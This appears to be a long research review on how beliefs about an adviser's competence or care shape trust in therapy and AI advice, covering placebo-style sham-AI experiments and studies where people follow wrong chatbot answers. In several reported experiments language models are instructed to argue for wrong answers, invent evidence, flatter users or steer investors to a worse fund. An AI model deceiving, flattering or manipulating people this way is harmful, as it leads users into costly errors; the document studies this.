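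Because people who form good alliances might have recovered anyway, Goldsmith and colleagues used an instrumental-variable analysis, which relies on differences that chance helped create. They combined the random assignment of patients to an offer of therapy with facts recorded at the start, such as symptom severity and years of education, to predict how many sessions each patient would attend and how good the alliance would be. They then used the predicted differences to estimate the effect on symptoms.

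With the best possible alliance, each extra session lowered the symptom score by 2.91 points (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 4.91). With the worst, each extra session raised it by 7.74 points (1.03 to 14.45), and higher scores mean worse symptoms. The model assumes a straight line between these extremes, so the two estimates imply:

change in symptom score per extra session ≈ 7.74 − 1.52 × alliance

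On that line, extra sessions do harm when the alliance score is below about 5.1 out of 7. Patients offered therapy averaged 6.22 points better on the outcome measure than those who had only routine care, so most patients probably had alliance scores above 5.1.

The figure for the worst alliance is hard to take literally. The trial offered eight sessions, six weekly and two later. Under the model, someone who attended all eight with an alliance of zero would score about 62 points worse, on a scale that spans only 180 points. Few people would keep seeing a therapist they trusted so little, so the trial probably included hardly any such patients. Alliance scores were also missing for 45% of the treated patients, though Goldsmith and colleagues report that their results did not depend much on how they handled the missing data.

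Goldsmith and colleagues call the result the first demonstration that the alliance has a causal effect on symptoms. This conclusion requires that the predictors changed the effect of therapy only through attendance and the alliance. If better-educated patients gained more from CBT because they found its exercises easier, the analysis would wrongly attribute that gain to the alliance. Symptoms may also affect the alliance, as Melau, Albert and Nordentoft (2018) report for similar patients in *Changes in psychopathology predict changes in working alliance in first episode psychosis*, but the method allows for this.

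If the result is right, it supports amplification, because good therapy helped more when patients had a better alliance. The trial can't test symmetry, because nobody received deliberately bad therapy. Therapists followed manuals under expert supervision, and independent raters checked recordings of their sessions.

The result also shows that a lack of trust can itself do harm, which the inference leaves out. In the simple model of advice, belief can't make helpful advice harmful, but in the psychosis trial the same therapy seemed to help some patients and harm others, depending on their alliance with the therapist. Time with a therapist whom a patient distrusts may be distressing, whatever the therapist says.

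A strong alliance may also protect patients from bad advice. A patient who trusts their therapist may find it easier to say that an exercise is making their panic attacks worse, and the therapist can then change it. Howe and colleagues argue that a doctor's warmth helps patients feel comfortable taking part in their own care. A strong alliance could therefore make patients follow more of a therapist's suggestions while reducing the number that are harmful. This is plausible, but neither the cream experiment nor the psychosis trial tested it.

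### How far the comparison with AI holds

Therapy and AI advice differ most in how they cause harm. Most therapy studies measure distress by asking patients about it, and a patient's beliefs can change distress directly. The clinician's claim about the cream became partly true because volunteers believed it. But if a chatbot wrongly says that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, believing it won't reduce the bleeding the combination can cause. A warm manner won't either, though it might calm someone who hears a frightening prediction.

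The lack of a stronger nocebo effect in the cream experiment is only weak reassurance about AI. The important question for factual advice is whether belief in the adviser's competence makes people more likely to act on wrong answers, and the volunteers in the cream experiment did not have to act on anything. The false-memory cases are somewhat closer, because patients accepted a false factual claim, but the claim was about their own past and they could not easily check it.

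The therapeutic alliance is also a poor measure of belief in an expert. To agree on goals and tasks, patients have to say what they want and object to what they don't. Someone who defers to a chatbot because it sounds like a doctor may do neither. Dependency on the therapist, which Wilhelm and colleagues list as a possible side effect of therapy, is closer to deference. But a high alliance score doesn't show whether a patient is dependent.

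Therapists also have training and supervision, and they usually see the patient again, so they have a chance to notice and correct a suggestion that goes badly. A chatbot user may never report back after taking the ibuprofen. The false-memory cases show that these safeguards can fail, especially when the therapist shares the mistaken belief. But where they work, they limit the harm that trust can do, so evidence from supervised therapy may understate the risk from an unsupervised AI adviser.

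AI could affect people through expectation alone. Blease (2025), in *Placebo, Nocebo, and Machine Learning*, argues that the wording of AI-written clinical notes and messages could produce both placebo and nocebo effects. Fluent, confident text may make the sender seem more competent than a rushed doctor's note full of abbreviations would. A hopeful summary might then help a patient feel better, while a pessimistic or inaccurate one might make them feel worse. Blease also suggests that AI could help clinicians phrase risks truthfully but less alarmingly, for example by saying that 80% of patients have no side effects rather than saying that 20% do.

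Blease did not test this argument in a trial and says direct evidence is still lacking. The argument also only partly supports the idea that a trusted AI does more harm, because in several of Blease's examples the nocebo effect comes from distrust, as when a patient notices an error, fears there might be one, or finds the AI's friendliness insincere. Such doubts are common. Blease cites a 2024 survey by KFF, a US health policy organisation, in which 56% of adults doubted the accuracy of health advice from chatbots. A patient who trusts a wrong message may avoid the anxiety of doubting it, but is also less likely to check it before acting on it.

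## What happens when people are told an AI is caring or powerful?

Researchers can test the effect of belief alone by keeping an AI system the same and changing only what people are told about it. Some experiments use a working chatbot and describe it in several ways. In others, researchers only pretend that an AI is helping, much as some patients in a drug trial get a sugar pill.

### One chatbot with three supposed motives

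In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI can increase perceived trustworthiness*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked 310 people to talk to a mental health chatbot for about 30 minutes and decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. The researchers first told one group that the chatbot cared about their well-being, another that it was manipulative and would try to deceive them, and a third that it had no motives. About half of each group used a chatbot built on GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and the rest used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s. Within each half, the chatbot was the same regardless of what people had been told.

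The description clearly changed how the 160 GPT-3 users rated the chatbot:

| Average rating of the GPT-3 chatbot (1 to 7) | Told it was caring | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy | 5.13 | 4.59 | 3.81 |
| Empathetic | 5.24 | 4.15 | 3.88 |
| Effective in giving mental health advice | 4.52 | 3.65 | 3.58 |
| Would recommend to a friend | 4.83 | 3.89 | 3.83 |

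Warning people about manipulation lowered their trust but had almost no effect on how good they thought the advice was. People who expected the chatbot to deceive them rated its advice at 3.58, against 3.65 for those who expected it to have no motives. Telling people that the chatbot was caring raised both trust and ratings of the advice. So people's beliefs about a chatbot's intentions can affect how competent they think it is, at least when those beliefs are favourable.

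Describing ELIZA as caring did not improve ratings of its advice, which averaged between 1.1 and 1.3 in all three groups, close to the lowest possible score. A description probably matters most when the system is good enough that people are unsure how good it is.

Most people accepted the two milder descriptions. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of the caring group thought the chatbot was caring, and 79% of the neutral group thought it had no motives. The 88% figure can describe only the GPT-3 users. The ratings were whole numbers, so their averages show roughly how many people gave them, and the averages in Pataranutaporn and colleagues' supplement imply that only about 15 of the 150 ELIZA users thought the chatbot was caring.

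Far fewer people accepted that the chatbot was manipulative. MIT News puts the share at 44%, while another figure reported for the study is 24%. The lower figure fits the data better, because the averages imply that about 33 people in the whole experiment saw the chatbot as manipulative. The researchers had told 95 people that it was, so even if all 33 were in that group, the share would be only 35%.

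Belief may also have changed the conversation. A language model bases each reply on what the user has written, so a suspicious user who writes coldly may get cooler answers, which then seem to confirm the suspicion. MIT News describes a feedback loop in both directions, but the supplement supports the negative loop better than the positive one. Pataranutaporn and colleagues used software to score the emotional tone of each message. When GPT-3 users thought the chatbot was manipulative, both their messages and its replies became more negative as the conversation went on. When they thought it was caring, its replies became slightly more positive on one of two scoring methods, but their own messages showed no trend. With ELIZA, tone changed little in any group.

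Even the downward trend is weak evidence that belief changed the conversation. It comes from about 16 people, and a message's place in the conversation explained only about 3% of the variation in its tone. The analysis also grouped people by what they believed after the chat, not by what the researchers had told them, so some may have become suspicious because the conversation was going badly. If the loop is real, however, two people with different beliefs might get different advice from the same chatbot. That would complicate the simple model of harm, in which belief affects whether people follow an answer but not what the answer is.

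The experiment varied what people were told about the chatbot's motives and measured their ratings. It is often cited as evidence that people trust an AI more if someone tells them it is good, but it did not vary the chatbot's supposed competence or measure harm. Nobody checked whether the advice was right or whether people followed it. Pataranutaporn's team warned that a flattering description might lead people to follow incorrect advice, which is plausible, but they did not test this.

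### AI help that did not exist

Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of supposed ability more directly in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*. Participants unscrambled letters to form words, and never had help from an AI. The researchers recruited 369 people for the first experiment and included 255 in the analysis. They told one group that an AI was reading their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam and choosing puzzles to suit them. They told another group that the difficulty would depend on their mistakes, and a third that nothing would be adjusted. In fact, everyone got the same 20 puzzles in random order.

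Only the story about mistakes reliably raised expectations, and people who heard it also rated their own performance higher afterwards. They solved 71.1% of the puzzles, compared with 70.6% for people who expected no help and 67.6% for the webcam group. These differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The analysis of the second experiment covered 75 of its 100 participants. Each person did 40 puzzles with the webcam AI supposedly on and 40 with it supposedly off. On average, they expected to solve 24.4 puzzles with the AI and 21.1 without it, but they actually solved about 24.5 and 24.3. They predicted their score with the AI almost exactly but underestimated what they could do alone. After doing the puzzles, they still thought they had done better with the AI.

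Kosch and colleagues also found that people who expected larger gains from the AI tended to gain more, with a correlation of 0.28. They suggest that belief may improve performance for some people. Practice could also explain this result, because half of the participants did the AI round second, when they had more experience and good reason to predict a higher score.

Some companies sell computer mice as "AI-assisted" when the only AI feature is a button that opens a chatbot. Critics call such exaggeration "AI washing". In *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary office mouse under three descriptions. In one round it was a normal mouse. In another, an AI was supposedly predicting and smoothing the cursor's path. In the third, an AI supposedly adjusted the cursor using signals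 from a sensor under the student's other hand. The researchers also staged a small connection error to make the set-up more convincing.

The students rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how well they expected to do with each set-up compared with the others. The average was 3.6 for the normal mouse and about 5.6 for each of the AI versions, so the elaborate story about body signals raised expectations no more than the simpler one. Performance hardly changed. On a standard measure that combines speed and accuracy, the students scored 5.54 bits per second with the normal mouse and 5.57 and 5.60 with the two supposed AI versions. Error rates were between 8% and 9% in all three rounds.

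Unlike the people who did word puzzles, the students did not rate the AI higher afterwards. Ratings of workload and ease of use did not differ reliably between the rounds, and the sensor version had the lowest average score for ease of use. In interviews, though, many said the AI mouse felt smoother or faster, and nobody suspected a trick. The students used a familiar tool and could feel what it was doing, which may have limited the effect on their ratings. With only 28 people, the experiment could also have missed small differences.

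### Can a bad description lower expectations?

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tested whether praising an AI raises people's expectations of it and criticizing it lowers them. In a laboratory, 64 people identified letters that flashed briefly on a screen. The researchers told some participants that an AI would adjust the pace of the task, and that it was reliable and had improved other people's performance. They told the rest that it was unreliable and had made people perform worse and feel more stressed. Everyone did the task with the AI supposedly on and with it supposedly off, but there was no AI.

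The negative description had no clear effect on expectations. Participants in both groups thought they would do better with the AI on. Their estimates from before and after the task averaged 142 correct answers out of 200 with the AI and 130 without it.

Participants did very slightly better when they thought the AI was on. They answered in 604 milliseconds on average instead of 611, and got 90.1% of the letters right instead of 89.4%. This is the best evidence in these studies that belief in an AI can improve performance, but the gain was tiny. For comparison, participants answered 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first.

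Some participants may not have read the description properly. In an online follow-up, Kloft and colleagues gave the negative description to 90 people and required about half of them to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. Participants who didn't have to pass this check expected to get about 20 more answers right out of 200 with the AI than without it, while those who did expected almost no difference. Even so, those who passed the check expected to be somewhat faster and do better overall with the AI. So inattention explains part of the optimism, and the rest seems to be a general belief that AI helps. Participants may also have found it hard to believe that anyone would build an AI that makes people worse at a task.

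People resisted a bad description more than a good one, both in this experiment and in the one with the mental health chatbot. But bad descriptions can still lower expectations of AI. Telling people that the mental health chatbot was manipulative lowered their trust in it, and in a newer experiment, people thought less of a chatbot when its description made it look outdated.

### Taking more risks with a sham aid

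People who believe in an AI may act less carefully even when it does nothing and so can't give them bad advice. Villa, Kosch and colleagues (2023) tested this with a card game in *The placebo effect of human augmentation*. Players turned over cards one at a time and could stop whenever they liked. Most cards earned 10 or 30 points, but one or three of the 27 cards in each round lost the player 250 or 750. Players therefore took more risk by turning over more cards.

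Participants wore a cap that recorded their brain activity. The researchers told them that an AI used the recordings to generate inaudible sounds that would sharpen their thinking and help them follow the cards as they were shuffled. No sounds were played, and the cards moved too fast for anyone to follow. Each person played 20 rounds with the aid supposedly on and 20 with it off. The 27 people in the analysis expected to score 480 points with the aid and 347 without it.

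Aalto University's press release about the study, *Blind trust in enhancement technologies encourages risk-taking*, states that belief in the aid made participants take greater risks, but the paper's result is narrower. Villa and colleagues found no reliable difference in the average number of cards people turned over with the aid on or off. Only people who expected a larger gain from the aid took more risk when they thought it was on.

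The researchers compared each person's play with the aid to their own play without it, so a general taste for gambling can't explain the result. But they did not control how much each person expected to gain. Someone who already planned to take more risks with the aid on might have predicted a higher score for that reason, in which case the expectation didn't cause the risk-taking. The finding is also tentative because the study included only 27 people.

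It is still an important hint of how belief could do harm without any wrong advice. Villa and colleagues cite research in which scuba divers who relied too heavily on their equipment were more likely to take risks. Similarly, a patient on warfarin who thinks that a health app checks for dangerous drug combinations may stop reading the labels on new medicines. If the app does no such checks, the patient is in more danger than with no app, even though it has given no false information. The simple model of harm, which counts only answers that people act on, would leave this out.

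### The same test with newer chatbots

GPT-3 is old by AI standards, and most of the sham-AI experiments took place before people had much experience with capable chatbots. That experience might make descriptions of an AI matter less. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested this with six models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 and from Claude 3 to Claude Sonnet 4. Unlike the mental health experiment, theirs varied how capable the chatbot was said to be.

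Each of the 162 participants saw a web page that gave a model's name, release year, and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the model they would use to a third of them, a stronger model to another third, and a weaker one to the rest. For example, someone might read about GPT-5 and then work with GPT-3.5. Participants used their model to recreate a picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny phrases from sets of letters.

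Before using the model, people told to expect a stronger one than they would get rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7. Those given an accurate description rated it 5.33, and those told to expect a weaker model rated it 4.79. In this study, understating the model's strength lowered ratings more than overstating it raised them, perhaps because "an older model" is easier to believe than "an AI that makes you worse". The gap between the groups narrowed after they used the models but did not close, and it was no smaller among people who often used chatbots.

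One passage in the paper places the first questionnaire before the web page, but the rest of the paper treats the first ratings as coming after it. If the questionnaire came first, the page could not have caused the initial gap in ratings.

As in the sham-AI studies, the description did not change the quality of people's work, which was better when the model was better. (GPT-5 scored the work, and its scores agreed only modestly with those of human raters, though the humans agreed no better with each other.) But the description may have changed how people worked. When inventing funny phrases, people who expected a stronger model than they received wrote more and shorter messages, and handed in text closer to the chatbot's wording. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the similarity was 0.32, compared with 0.17 for people who expected a weaker model.

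This may mean that people copy more from an AI they think is good, but some of the difference in how they worked may have come from the models themselves. The weakest model can only be oversold and the strongest only undersold, so the people who expected too much were more often using weak models.

Morabito and colleagues also explain why descriptions might matter more for advice than for tasks like these. When people write something with a chatbot, the model does much of the writing whether or not they trust it. But when they ask for advice, they have to decide whether to accept it, so any change in how much they rely on the model directly affects the outcome. The lack of an effect on puzzles, mouse clicks and job applications is therefore weak evidence that descriptions are harmless when the advice is wrong.

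Even so, changing how people see an adviser does not always change how they use its advice. Von Felten and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Leffrang and Mueller in which calling an ordinary statistical model "AI" changed how people saw it but not how much they used its advice. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a similar result for a chatbot that flatters its users.

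## Do people follow wrong AI answers more when they think the AI is competent?

Most of the experiments that described an AI as caring or powerful measured people's ratings or performance. To test whether belief makes wrong advice more influential, researchers have to give people wrong advice and vary what they believe about the adviser. Jones and colleagues did this by giving an assistant a good or bad track record before it offered the advice whose influence they measured.

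Their participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. For example, they had to say whether a billiard ball or a scaled-down Earth of the same size is smoother. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation.

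The adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to invent evidence. Its first four answers gave it a track record. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

### How much influence does a good record add?

In the first experiment, the researchers told 123 students the correct answer after every conversation. On the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about, students switched to the assistant's answer 95% of the time if the assistant had been right in all four earlier conversations, 80% if it had been right in two, and 61% if it had always been wrong.

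On the fifth question, the assistant gave about half of the students a right answer and the rest a wrong one, with no clear difference in how many it persuaded. Of the 24 students who heard a wrong answer from an assistant with a perfect record, 23 accepted it.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students, who never learned the correct answers. The assistant's record now made no difference. Students switched 90% of the time if it had always been right, 88% if it had been right half the time, and 89% if it had always been wrong.

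These students were unsure of their answers, so they had little reason to resist. The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test. The fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. The experiment randomly varied whether students received feedback, whether the assistant's record was good or bad, and whether they had a conversation or just saw a one-line message naming the supposedly correct answer.

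| Share of students who gave up a confident, correct answer | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line message, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line message, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Among students who had conversations and received feedback, seeing a good record raised the share who followed wrong advice from 21% to 67%. This is the most direct evidence that trusting an AI more makes its bad advice more harmful, because the final advice was wrong for everyone and the record each student saw was random. Without feedback, the rates were 38% and 48%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

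A good record also made the one-line message more persuasive, so students may have learned only how reliable the assistant's answers were, without forming any bond with it. Conversation also increased the assistant's influence, whether its record was good or bad.

The experiment can't show which beliefs changed. A run of correct answers suggests that an adviser is competent and that it is trying to help, so the assistant's good record probably strengthened both beliefs among students.

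### Why feedback matters

Students without feedback noticed some of the wrong answers. When the assistant disagreed with them in the first four conversations of the third experiment, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. But rejecting its wrong answers did not make them more suspicious on the fifth question. Jones and colleagues suggest that students were sure enough to keep their own answer without concluding that the assistant was unreliable.

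The second experiment shows the same gap between judgment and behaviour. Students rated how often the assistant was wrong on a scale from 1 to 7, giving 3.0 to the one that had always been right and 4.0 to the one that had always been wrong, but they then followed both equally often.

People who ask an AI for advice often get no clear feedback. Someone who follows its career advice may wait years for a result and never learn how the alternative would have turned out. Feedback can also mislead. A patient on warfarin who takes ibuprofen on a chatbot's advice may not bleed that time, and may then trust the chatbot more.

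When people get no feedback on an AI's accuracy, they may judge it by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, asked people to predict whether participants in real speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. The first 20 cases were ones that most people answered confidently and in the same way. One model agreed with the majority on 40% of these cases, another on 70% and a third on all of them. Nobody learned how accurate the models were. In the next ten cases, people relied more on a model if it had agreed with them more often.

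Agreement is a useful clue to an AI's accuracy only if people's confident answers tend to be right. Lu and Yin deliberately included cases on which most people were confidently wrong, and they warn that people may rely too much on a model that shares their biases. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, 45% of the answers students gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. An assistant that usually agrees with its users could therefore earn trust without being accurate. The students in those experiments could not use agreement as a clue, however, because every assistant agreed with them on exactly two of the first four questions.

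### Do people start out trusting an AI?

Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in language models and lose it when they see errors, rather than gaining trust as they see successes. Their fourth experiment, with adults from an online panel, partly tested this. When the model disagreed with participants in the first conversation, it persuaded 83% of them. After four correct answers, it persuaded 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the persuasion rate of the assistant that was right half the time fell from 77% to 54% over four conversations.

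The third experiment fits this conclusion less well. Without feedback, the assistant persuaded about 44% of students to abandon their confident answers. The figure was 67% among students who learned that it had been right four times, and 21% among those who learned that it had been wrong four times. Learning of its successes seems to have raised its influence about as much as learning of its errors lowered it, although this comparison uses the reported averages and was not a planned test. Feedback also showed every student that they had been confidently wrong on two questions. This may have made them more willing to follow advice, which would explain part of the rise.

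In the other experiments, a perfect record may not have been able to increase the adviser's influence much because nearly everyone was already following the advice, as students did on questions they were unsure about. More trust can raise the follow rate substantially when people have a firm view of their own.

The fourth experiment may also have underestimated the gain from a good record. The model mostly argued for correct answers in the first conversations but was right only half the time in the last ones. When the researchers compared the last conversations with first conversations in which it was also right half the time, its success rose from 74% to 90%. But they had not planned this analysis, and another reasonable comparison left the increase in doubt.

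### Human advisers and flattery

In the fourth experiment, some participants got advice from another participant instead of from OpenAI's GPT-5. The human advisers had the same instructions as the model to argue for a set answer. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was the model and 65% when it was a person.

A better record made the model more persuasive. On the last question, the model persuaded 90% of participants if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

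One likely reason is that the human advisers often could not explain a correct answer. When arguing for one, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One adviser wrote that Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall. An explanation like that does little for the adviser's reputation, even if feedback then shows that the answer was right. People may also expect a machine, more than a person, to keep performing as it has before.

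On the last question, the model persuaded 78% of participants when it was right and 63% when it was wrong. Human advisers persuaded 65% when they were right and 33% when they were wrong. The gap between right and wrong advice was 15 percentage points for the model and 32 for human advisers, but the experiment was too small to establish that these gaps differ.

The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Of those who talked to the model, 94% correctly guessed it was an AI. About half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI, and they were persuaded about as often as those who correctly thought it was human. Merely believing that an adviser is an AI may therefore add little to its influence, though this comparison involves only about 120 people.

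The researchers also used a language model to label the persuasive tactics in all 3,563 conversations from the four experiments. When the AI flattered the participant in its opening message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high. The AI was less likely to persuade people when it appealed to authority, but this link disappeared once the analysis included the other tactics. The researchers did not assign these tactics at random, so the results don't show that flattery caused people to agree. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in the subject were no harder to persuade, but those who enjoyed effortful thinking were somewhat more resistant.

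The exact percentages may not hold in everyday use. The first three experiments involved undergraduates at one American university. Nobody earned money for correct answers, and the researchers measured opinions immediately after each conversation. There were only two possible answers, so anyone who came to doubt their own had just one alternative. The assistants also argued as persuasively as they could for assigned answers, whereas an ordinary chatbot usually makes mistakes without trying to persuade anyone.

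The first experiment is also not a clean test of beliefs about AI, because its instructions described "an advisor" that might not always be correct, without saying it was an AI. Students may have judged this particular advisor without drawing on what they already thought of AI.

### Does a stated accuracy figure change what people do?

A company can claim that its system is accurate before users have seen a track record. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested the effect of such claims on 1,994 people, again using speed-dating predictions. Each person made a prediction, saw the model's prediction and could then change their own. The researchers told some people nothing about the model's accuracy and told each of the others that it had been correct in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases.

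Everyone saw the same predictions, so only the stated accuracy could explain differences between the groups. The accuracy claims were also true, because the researchers had built four models that differed in accuracy on earlier cases but made identical predictions for the 40 cases in the experiment.

The stated accuracy affected how often people changed their prediction to match the model's and how much they said they trusted the model. After 20 cases, people learned that the model had been right on 80% of them. The stated accuracy still affected their behaviour after that, but less. Paying people for correct predictions made no clear difference.

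In another experiment, Yin and colleagues varied the model's actual accuracy. Telling people the model was highly accurate still had an effect after they saw it get every case right, but almost none after they saw it get only 55% right. Later analysis suggested that people compared the model's performance with their own. They usually trusted it more if it had done better than they had, unless it had fallen far short of its stated accuracy.

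This is good evidence that a claim of competence can increase reliance, at least until people learn how the system performs. It is less direct evidence about wrong advice, because the measure of reliance combined right and wrong predictions. Four of the first 20 predictions were wrong. If people couldn't tell which, a higher stated accuracy would have made them follow more of those too.

Even an unimpressive accuracy figure may increase trust in an AI. In a deception-detection experiment in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people trusted a system more when they saw any accuracy figure than when they saw none, even if the figure was 50%. Higher figures increased trust further. Explaining the 50% figure as a frequency removed almost all of its effect, so people may have treated the presence of a number as a sign of quality without thinking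 about what it meant.

In their second experiment, Lu and Yin told people after the first 20 cases that the model had been right either 50% or 80% of the time. From then on, how much people relied on the model depended mostly on that figure, and how often it had agreed with them no longer mattered. Using the figure is better than using agreement if the figure is honest and the later questions resemble the earlier ones. But if a company overstates its system's accuracy, users may ignore disagreements that should have made them suspicious.

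In all these experiments, the advice consisted only of a prediction. A conversational AI can also explain its answer and reply to objections, so a stated accuracy figure might matter less, or it might make the explanation more convincing.

### A bank's chatbot and the worse fund

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of Bayreuth in which people had conversations with a chatbot and the researchers varied who was behind it. Participants invested part of an income of 100 units in each of six periods. After deciding how much to invest, they chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged 2 units per purchase and 9% of the fund's value at the end, while the other charged 6 units and 3%.

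Because the funds earned the same returns, which one was better depended on how much a person invested, not on the market. If someone invests *x* units per period, fees leave the equivalent of 0.91(*x* − 2) in the fund with low purchase costs and 0.97(*x* − 6) in the fund with a low final fee. The two are equal when *x* is about 66.7, so the first fund is better for smaller investments and the second for larger ones. A person who invests all 100 units ends up with about 2% less in the fund if they choose the wrong provider.

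The researchers instructed the chatbot, which used OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, to promote one of the two funds, chosen at random. They presented it to some people as a neutral AI adviser and to others as their bank's adviser. They told the second group that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus depending on which fund the investor chose, but didn't say which choice would earn it. A further group got advice from another participant, who earned a commission if the investor chose a particular fund.

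| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Bank's chatbot | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Financial professional (small extra group) | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of people chose the better fund. A neutral chatbot raised this share by more than 23 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by more than 29 when it promoted the worse one. Presenting the chatbot as the bank's changed almost nothing. Whichever fund it promoted, Greubel and colleagues found no evidence of the extra scepticism they had expected towards the bank.

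Beliefs about an adviser may still matter despite this result. A bank may seem to know more about funds than an anonymous chatbot, but the bonus gave people a reason to doubt the bank's motives, and the effects of these two beliefs could have cancelled out. People may also have paid little attention to the description once the chatbot began explaining the fees.

People who would probably have chosen well without help were also vulnerable to bad advice. Among those who invested at least 67 units, 87.7% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48.4% did when the neutral chatbot promoted the worse one. Many of them may have been following a simple rule, such as choosing the lower management fee, without understanding why it worked. If so, a fluent argument about purchase costs could easily have changed their minds.

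The chatbot steered people more strongly than lay advisers did. Greubel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini rate how persuasive each conversation was, without telling it which advisers were human. Conversations with the AI averaged 6.2 out of 9, and those with human advisers averaged 4.7. Adjusting for this rating reduced the gap in success between AI and human advisers from 12.2 percentage points to 2.2, which suggests that better arguments explain much of the AI's advantage. However, the gap was 6.3 points when the analysis also included measures of language style. The researchers therefore can't rule out that people also gave the advice more weight because it came from an AI.

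The researchers ran the different versions on different days, so they did not randomly assign people to a neutral chatbot, a bank's chatbot or a human. Within each version, they did randomly choose which fund to promote. The evidence that the chatbot could help or mislead people is therefore stronger than the evidence about the effect of who gave the advice.

### People who already trust AI

A third way to look for an effect of belief is to compare people who trust AI a lot with people who trust it little. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer was wrong. Most could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and confidently give the obvious wrong answer to others.

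In their first study, people without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those who could use it solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Those who consulted it accepted 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, a difference of only 13 percentage points. Access to the chatbot also raised people's confidence by nearly 12 points on a 100-point scale, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

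People who trusted AI more were more likely to accept its mistakes, with the odds of following a wrong answer about 3.5 times as high for each additional standard deviation of trust. They also opened the chatbot more often. In the simple model of harm, trust may therefore increase both the number of answers people receive and the share of harmful ones they follow.

This correlation is much weaker evidence than an experiment that changes people's beliefs. Shaw and Nave measured trust after the puzzles, so following the chatbot may have increased people's trust, rather than trust making them follow it. In the first study, people never learned which answers were wrong, so someone who had accepted most of the answers could easily have concluded that the AI was reliable.

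A third factor might also affect both trust and reliance. For example, a person who wants to finish quickly may accept whatever the chatbot suggests and later give AI a favourable rating. The researchers measured two obvious candidates: how much people enjoy effortful thinking and how well they did on a short intelligence test. Both were only weakly related to trust, so they probably don't explain much of the link, but other factors might. The researchers also asked about trust, which covers more than a belief that the chatbot is good at puzzles.

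The third study supports the case for feedback. Some participants were paid for each correct answer and told immediately whether they were right. They still followed more than half of the chatbot's wrong answers, but they rejected 42.3% of them, compared with 20.0% among participants who received neither payment nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers. The gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers was about 35 percentage points with payment and feedback, compared with about 8 without them. Because the same participants received both, the study doesn't show how much each contributed.

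### When an AI answer replaces "I don't know"

People can also avoid the harm of a wrong answer by declining to choose one. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI makes people less likely to decline. In five experiments, 3,132 people were given six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see answers from a language model that the researchers chose partly because it was almost always wrong on these questions.

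In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined only 3%. In another, average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it. But across the experiments, when no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and only 9.2% with it. The advice must therefore have replaced some correct answers as well as some admissions of ignorance.

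These results might show that people believed the AI was competent, or only that a ready answer is hard to resist. The researchers never displayed the model's name or said how good it was. In the last experiment, the answers appeared automatically, so people didn't have to trust the AI enough to ask it anything. They declined to answer only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% without AI. When nothing is at stake, someone might copy an answer from the screen because it takes less effort than leaving the box blank.

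The experiments with money help to separate these explanations. In one of them, people gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. If *p* is the chance that an answer is right, the expected gain from giving it is:

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents

Answering is worthwhile only if the answer has a more than 50% chance of being right. People without AI declined only 21% of the questions, although their average confidence was 37.7. Many were willing to guess at poor odds, so giving an answer doesn't prove that someone believed it. People who could consult the AI declined just 2%, which suggests but doesn't prove that they thought its answers were probably right.

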